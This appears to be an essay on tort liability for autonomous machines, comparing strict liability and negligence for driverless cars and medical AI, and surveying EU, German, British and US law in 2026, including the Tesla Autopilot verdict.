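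The three rules have similar effects on who drives but different effects on who is compensated. Suppose the machine would have avoided nine out of ten of the careful driver's crashes. She expects to pay €90 a year under Abbott's test and €100 under strict liability. Driving herself is worth €110 to her, including the €50 she saves by not switching, so she keeps driving under both. A driver who gets only €20 of pleasure from driving values it at €70 and will switch under either rule. She would also be negligent under the Hand formula if she kept driving. But the first driver's victims get nothing under the Hand formula, while strict liability compensates all of them. Under strict liability, the judge also doesn't have to put a monetary value on anyone's pleasure, because drivers do that themselves when they decide whether to pay the premium.

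Eidenmüller could answer that a driver who gives up driving because of the premium is just as displaced as one who gives it up because a court found her negligent. That is true, but the pressure to stop driving may be modest. Abbott expects insurance for human drivers to become prohibitively expensive relative to insurance for self-driving cars. In the example, it costs ten times as much but still only €100. Most drivers already insure against the crashes they cause by carelessness, so strict liability would add only the crashes for which nobody is to blame. Germany already makes the keeper of an ordinary car liable for injuries without proof of fault, and people there still drive.

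Premiums could rise further if the safest drivers switched first, leaving the worst to share the cost. Even a modest premium would push out poorer drivers before richer ones, however much they loved driving. Eidenmüller's concern for distributive justice applies here, but it supports subsidising poor drivers' insurance more than it supports leaving injured cyclists to pay their own hospital bills.

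### Do doctors have to use AI?

Medicine differs from driving because doctors have a large say in their own standard of care. In England the rule comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). John Bolam suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy, which his doctor had given without a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants, and the hospital won. Under the Bolam test, doctors are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of doctors skilled in the field accepts as proper. Since *Bolitho* (1997), courts may reject that body's opinion if it does not stand up to logical analysis, though they rarely do.

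A better machine therefore doesn't raise the standard merely by existing. As long as a responsible body of radiologists reads scans unaided, any radiologist may do so. Once nearly all of them use software, a radiologist who refuses will struggle to find colleagues to defend the refusal. American courts also defer to medical custom, but not always. Abbott cites *Helling v. Carey* (1974), in which Washington's supreme court held eye specialists liable for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although the profession didn't routinely test people her age. The test was cheap and harmless and might have saved her sight, so the decision is close to an application of the Hand formula.

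In a legal statement in July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, applied the English rules to AI and confirmed that a professional can be liable for failing to use it. The taskforce's chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, according to Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim*. The test, as quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*, is whether a reasonable professional of comparable rank or specialism should have used AI in that context. Courts would look at guidance from professional bodies and expert evidence of what competent colleagues do.

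Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that "Bolam still applies" to doctors. The statement is guidance and does not bind courts, and the law firm Burges Salmon notes that few cases about AI liability have reached them. English doctors could therefore face a duty to use AI, but no general duty exists yet.

Even a general duty for doctors to use the machine would be milder than what Eidenmüller fears for drivers, because doctors would not have to match the machine unaided. A radiologist can meet that standard by switching on the software, and she keeps her job as long as she adds something to its findings.

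Evidence suggests that doctors and AI can work well together. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which reported cancer detection results for more than 100,000 women in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 breast cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 for pairs of radiologists without it. The AI group had almost the same rate of false alarms and needed 44% fewer readings. This is good evidence for a standard of care that includes AI in breast screening, but it is little evidence of how AI would perform without radiologists.

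In a more dramatic comparison the same year, Microsoft's diagnostic system solved up to 85.5% of 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while 21 practising doctors averaged 20% on a sample of them. But the doctors were not allowed to consult colleagues or look anything up, as they would with such patients. The journal had also chosen the cases for their difficulty, so the gap could be much smaller in an ordinary clinic.

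The harder legal problem arises when a doctor uses the AI and disagrees with it. Bettelheim (2026) reports in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* that researchers found such doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. The American Medical Association, the largest group of American doctors, wants legislators to shield doctors when AI injures a patient even though they used it as intended (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026, *Docs' AI angst*). Its issue brief also assigns responsibilities to developers and health organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*).

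Each part is understandable, but together they could make it safer for the doctor to agree with the machine even when doing so is wrong for the patient. Suppose a doctor and an AI disagree about 100 patients, and the AI is right in 80 cases and the doctor in the other 20. If she always defers to the AI, she will misdiagnose 20 patients. If she can recognise half of the cases in which she is right, and defers in the rest, she will misdiagnose only ten. Fear of a lawsuit may lead her to defer every time, which would mean ten more misdiagnoses.

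Doctors who rely on AI may also lose the skill that makes their disagreement useful. In a study of four Polish endoscopy centres published in 2025, doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of colonoscopies before they began using AI, and in 22% of those they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the fall. But if the effect is real, a duty to use AI could gradually remove the independent check that patients need when the AI is wrong. A welfarist has as much reason as Eidenmüller to want courts to protect a doctor's reasoned disagreement.

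## Who should pay when an autonomous machine causes an accident?

When a driverless car hits a cyclist, there is no driver to sue. Eidenmüller discussed who should pay instead most fully in his 2017 article on robots, where he set existing law aside and asked which rule a legislator starting from scratch should choose. He chose the car manufacturer over four alternatives: the producer of the AI if it is a separate company, the owner, the car itself, and nobody.

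### The five candidates

If nobody had to pay, manufacturers would ignore the cost of accidents and make too many cars too cheaply. Eidenmüller also expected that people would then be very reluctant to buy or use driverless cars. These effects oppose each other, so the country might end up with too many cars or too few. Either way, the cyclist would bear a loss she could do little to prevent.

The manufacturer develops the car and knows its technology best. When a Google car struck a bus in California in 2016, for example, the company quickly worked out why. The manufacturer is probably what economists call the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent accidents at the lowest cost. Suppose a fault will cause €1,000 of accidents. The manufacturer could correct it for €10, while the owner could avoid the accidents only by spending €300 on taxis. If the manufacturer has to pay for the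 accidents, it will spend the €10 to correct the fault.

Eidenmüller wanted victims to claim only from the car manufacturer, even if a separate AI producer's software caused the crash. He thought that courts would struggle to disentangle the causes of an accident in such a complex product, and that the manufacturer controls the whole system. The manufacturer could then recover the money from its supplier under their contract. This is less convincing if a carmaker buys a complete driving system that it barely understands. The software company may then be the cheapest cost avoider, but it will have a reason to prevent accidents only if the carmaker has enough bargaining power to insist on a contract that makes the software company pay.

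The owner of a driverless car has little influence over how it drives but decides how much it is used. A taxi that is out all day will have more accidents than a private car of the same model. Eidenmüller therefore suggested that owners might share the liability according to how much they use their cars, or that every sale should come with insurance priced by manufacturer, model and use. Insurers already sold ordinary drivers "black box" policies, priced using a device that records how far, how fast and when a car travels.

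The last candidate is the car itself. Manufacturers cannot fully foresee what a car that learns will do, so legislators might one day excuse them from liability and give the car legal personality, with compulsory insurance to pay its debts. Abbott objects that computers have no property and that the threat of liability would not influence them. Insurance would solve the first problem, but whoever paid the premium would bear the liability in practice.

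Eidenmüller also wanted the law to require manufacturers to carry insurance, in case they became insolvent. He thought the market was already moving his way, since Volvo had announced in 2015 that it would take responsibility for its self-driving cars.

### Why strict liability?

Eidenmüller preferred strict liability to negligence for two reasons, which he repeated in his 2018 Oxford Law Blogs post, although that post left open who should pay for car accidents. First, a court applying negligence law would have to work out how much care is efficient in building a driverless car, which is extremely difficult with new and complex technology. Second, only strict liability regulates the activity level, which is how many cars are sold and how far they drive. Under negligence law, a manufacturer that has taken every sensible precaution owes nothing, however many cars it sells and however many people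 they injure. Under strict liability, it has to pay for the injuries, so it will add their cost to the price, and people who value the car at less than its full cost will not buy it.

But Eidenmüller's own 2017 rule secures neither advantage, because it still requires a defective product. To decide whether a car is defective, a court usually has to decide how safe it should have been, which is much the same question as how much care was efficient. And if a car without a defect injures somebody, the manufacturer pays nothing, so the car's price leaves out the cost of such injuries. To get what he wants, a legislator would have to make somebody pay for every accident the car causes, whether or not the car is defective.

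The third legal question is the one on which Eidenmüller expects welfarists and their opponents to agree. He thinks a Kantian would probably have no strong view, since worries about privacy and liberty concern whether driverless cars should be on the road at all and have little to do with who pays after a crash. If anything, a Kantian might lean towards strict liability because it protects human safety better. Strict liability might also mean fewer driverless cars, but he gives that less weight.

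Some Kantians strongly oppose strict liability. Ernest Weinrib, a Canadian legal philosopher, argued in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) that it is unjust because it makes people pay merely for having acted, even if they have wronged nobody. A manufacturer that built its car as carefully as possible might make the same argument. Eidenmüller could answer that a company which puts machines among people for profit should bear the risk it has chosen to create, but he would then need to argue from fairness as well as safety.

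In the same post, he proposes that if machines take over the crucial parts of diagnosis or treatment, their owners should be strictly liable in malpractice cases. This is hard to reconcile with his argument for holding manufacturers liable, because a hospital, like a motorist, cannot rewrite its machine's software. But the hospital does choose the machine, decide which patients the machine examines and whether a doctor checks the result, and can negotiate with the manufacturer over who bears the cost of mistakes. Abbott opposes making owners liable partly because they are often the most likely victims, but this reason does not apply to hospitals, where the victims are patients.

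There is a good case for letting patients claim from the hospital and the hospital claim from the manufacturer. A company that runs a fleet of driverless taxis is in much the same position as the hospital, so Eidenmüller's answer for medicine gives him a reason to revise his answer for taxis.

Strict liability could also discourage hospitals from using a machine that is better than their doctors. Suppose the machine finds 90 of every 100 tumours and doctors find 80, and that carelessness explains five of the doctors' 20 misses. The hospital pays for all ten of the machine's misses, but only for the doctors' five careless ones. It therefore pays for fewer mistakes if it keeps the doctors, although ten more patients go undiagnosed.

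### When fewer machines mean more accidents

The same can happen on the road. Suppose a carefully made driverless car causes €200 of harm in accidents each year, all to strangers, and is worth €150 a year to its buyer after all other costs. Under negligence law the manufacturer owes nothing, so the car sells. The buyer gains €150 and strangers lose €200, which leaves society €50 worse off. If the manufacturer has to pay for every accident, the price rises by €200 a year and the buyer no longer wants the car. So far this supports Eidenmüller's argument about the activity level.

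Now suppose that the buyer would otherwise drive an ordinary car. It is also worth €150 a year to her, but it causes €500 of accidents, of which she bears only €100 through her insurance premium, because many victims cannot prove that she was careless. Three rules leave her with the following amounts each year:

| Who pays for every accident | Driverless car | Ordinary car | Her choice | Accident costs |
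|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | €150 | €50 | Driverless car | €200 |
| Driverless cars only | −€50 | €50 | Ordinary car | €500 |
| Both kinds of car | −€50 | −€350 | No car | €0 |

If strict liability applies only to the machine, she keeps the more dangerous car, and accidents cost €300 a year more than if she had switched.

In the Oxford Law Blogs post, Eidenmüller describes the loss of some driverless cars as a "marginal reduction of choice opportunities". That is fair if the people who go without one take the train, but if they drive themselves, other people will be injured as a result. He cannot treat those injuries as minor when human safety was his reason for thinking that a Kantian would prefer strict liability.

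How much harm strict liability for machines alone does depends on how safe the machines are. In the example, the buyer switches once the driverless car causes less than €100 of accidents a year, which means it must be more than five times as safe as she is. A car with Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injury crashes would bring the €500 down to €90, which is just enough. The rule therefore does the most harm while machines are safer than people but not yet much safer, and carmakers whose systems are less safe than Waymo's may be in that position for years.

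### Abbott's negligence rule

Abbott would solve the problem by treating machines more leniently. A supplier that proves its machine is safer on average than a person would be liable only for negligence. The court would ask whether a reasonable person would have done what the machine did. If the machine fell short of that standard, the supplier would pay, however carefully the machine had been designed.

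The negligence rule applies only where a machine does a job that a person could have done. If the software running an unmanned crane drops a steel frame in the wrong place, that is a mistake an operator could have made, so the rule applies. If the crane tips over, ordinary product liability applies, because no person could have replaced the crane itself. Victims could also bring back strict liability by successfully challenging the safety record. In Abbott's example, a manufacturer predicts one death per 200 million miles, but victims show that its cars have caused one per 50 million.

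Abbott accepts that strict liability gives manufacturers a stronger reason to improve their products, but he thinks replacing human drivers matters more. He imagines one human and one machine that each drive ten billion miles. The human causes one death per 100 million miles and the machine one per billion, so they cause 100 and 10 deaths, or 110 in total. Making the machine ten times safer reduces the total to 101, while replacing the human with a second, unimproved machine reduces it to 20.

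The arithmetic is right, but it does not show that negligence is the best way to get people to switch, because lawmakers can instead apply strict liability to ordinary cars too. The buyer in the table then buys neither car, because neither is worth its full cost. If each car were worth €450 a year to her, she would gain €250 from the driverless car and lose €50 on the ordinary one, so she would switch. Strict liability for both therefore removes the dangerous car's advantage and compensates anyone either car injures. Under Abbott's rule, a victim gets nothing if the machine drove as well as a reasonable person.

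Abbott replies that most consumers would rather avoid an accident than have better odds of compensation. That would be a good answer if they had to choose, but strict liability for both kinds of car offers them safety as well as better odds of compensation.

His rule may still be easier to pass, since few politicians want to raise the premiums of millions of drivers. But he also discusses paying people to switch. A past American scheme gave owners of old cars vouchers worth $3,500 to $4,500 towards new ones, and a government could do the same for driverless cars. If only driverless cars were strictly liable, a subsidy of just over €100 a year would persuade the buyer in the table to switch. That would prevent €300 of accidents, and anyone still injured would be compensated.

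### What counts as a defect?

Abbott's contrast between strict liability for machines and negligence for people is also smaller than it looks, because product liability still requires a defect. A manufacturing defect, such as a brake that the factory fitted badly, is fairly easy to prove because the victim can compare the car with the maker's plans. But when software shared by a whole fleet misjudges a situation, the car usually matches the plans exactly, and the victim has to show that the plans themselves were unreasonably dangerous.

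In *Robot Liability* (2019), Gerhard Wagner, Eidenmüller's co-author, argues that courts deciding whether an autonomous system is defective should ask whether the system as a whole causes an unreasonable number of accidents. He rejects the test of whether a careful human driver would have avoided the accident, because machines and people fail in different situations. A machine never gets drunk, but it might overlook a pale lorry against a bright sky that almost any driver would see. If every such mistake counted as a defect, the manufacturer would pay for the accidents peculiar to machines and get no credit for those its machines prevent.

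Suppose a software change would have prevented the crash with the lorry and nine others like it, but caused 15 new crashes, perhaps because the car would brake for shadows. On Wagner's approach, lacking that change does not make the software defective.

A court still has to decide how many accidents are reasonable. It could compare the software with the safest on the market, but then every company except the leader would risk liability. If the leader's cars caused 90 accidents per billion miles and a rival's caused 100, the rival might have to pay for all 100 and the leader for none. Wagner objects to this benchmark because of its effect on competition. A car may also learn to drive dangerously after it is sold, and the court then has to decide whether it was defective when it left the factory.

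Although Abbott's rule is lenient, it may be better for some victims than Wagner's version of product liability. An attentive person would have seen the lorry, so under Abbott's rule the machine was negligent and the supplier pays. Under Wagner's approach, the supplier may owe nothing if its fleet has a good record. To challenge that record, the victim would need data that only the manufacturer has.

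### The law in December 2026

The European Union has kept the requirement of a defect but made defects easier to prove. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. Cars sold earlier stay under the 1985 directive.

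The new directive counts software as a product and requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning after sale when they judge whether it is defective. Manufacturers normally escape liability if the defect probably arose later, but they cannot use this defence if the cause was software, or a missing safety update, that was still within their control. This exception should cover most dangerous behaviour that a car learns while its maker can still update it. A product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so a company is not liable just for trailing the market leader.

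Victims also get help with evidence. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it knows. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if there was an obvious malfunction, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut each of these presumptions.

This is close to Eidenmüller's 2017 proposal, with two differences. Victims can also claim from the maker of a defective component, including software, whereas he wanted them to claim only from the car manufacturer. And manufacturers can avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some cases. The defence could matter a lot for learning systems, whose mistakes are often hard to predict.

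In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second EU law to help victims who sue for negligence. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have created a rebuttable presumption of causation and let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems. In 2020, Parliament had asked for more, including strict liability for operators of such systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

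Politicians still disagree about who should pay. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability act in October 2026, while the centre-right answered that the EU's AI Act was enough. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. But such a charger is plainly defective, and the revised directive already covers it. Cases in which a generally safe machine makes an unusual mistake are harder.

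Germany largely avoids the question of defects in road accidents by making the car's keeper strictly liable. The keeper is roughly the person who runs the car at their own expense, and the only general excuse under the Road Traffic Act is force majeure, an extraordinary external event. Insurance is compulsory, and the insurer can try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The EU directive leaves such national rules in place. Since keepers pay whether a person or a machine was driving, German law does not give the ordinary car the advantage it had in the table. It is a little stricter on machines, because the maximum payment for deaths and injuries in one accident is €10 million if an automated system was driving, twice the usual limit.

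In Britain, too, victims can be compensated before anyone settles whether the manufacturer is liable. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer must compensate the victim if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The person in the driving seat can claim too, though the insurer may refuse to pay a policyholder who tampered with the software or knowingly failed to install a critical update. After paying, the insurer can claim against whoever was responsible for the accident.

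This is generous to victims, but someone injured by a human driver in Britain still has to prove negligence. Insurers of driverless cars will therefore pay for some accidents that insurers of ordinary cars would not, as in the second row of the table. The safer the machines are, the less this will affect premiums.

American victims mostly rely on negligence and product liability, and juries can add punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a prominent case about Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. In 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car ran through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon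 Angulo. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, which would reduce them to about $129 million. They argued that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation and that Florida law sets this limit.

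The innovation argument is stronger against the punitive damages than against the compensation. A company that pays for the harm it causes faces the true cost of its product, which is what Eidenmüller wants strict liability to achieve. If it regularly has to pay several times as much, it may hold back a machine that would have saved lives. But punitive damages can make up for cases in which a careless company pays nothing because victims never sue or cannot get the evidence.
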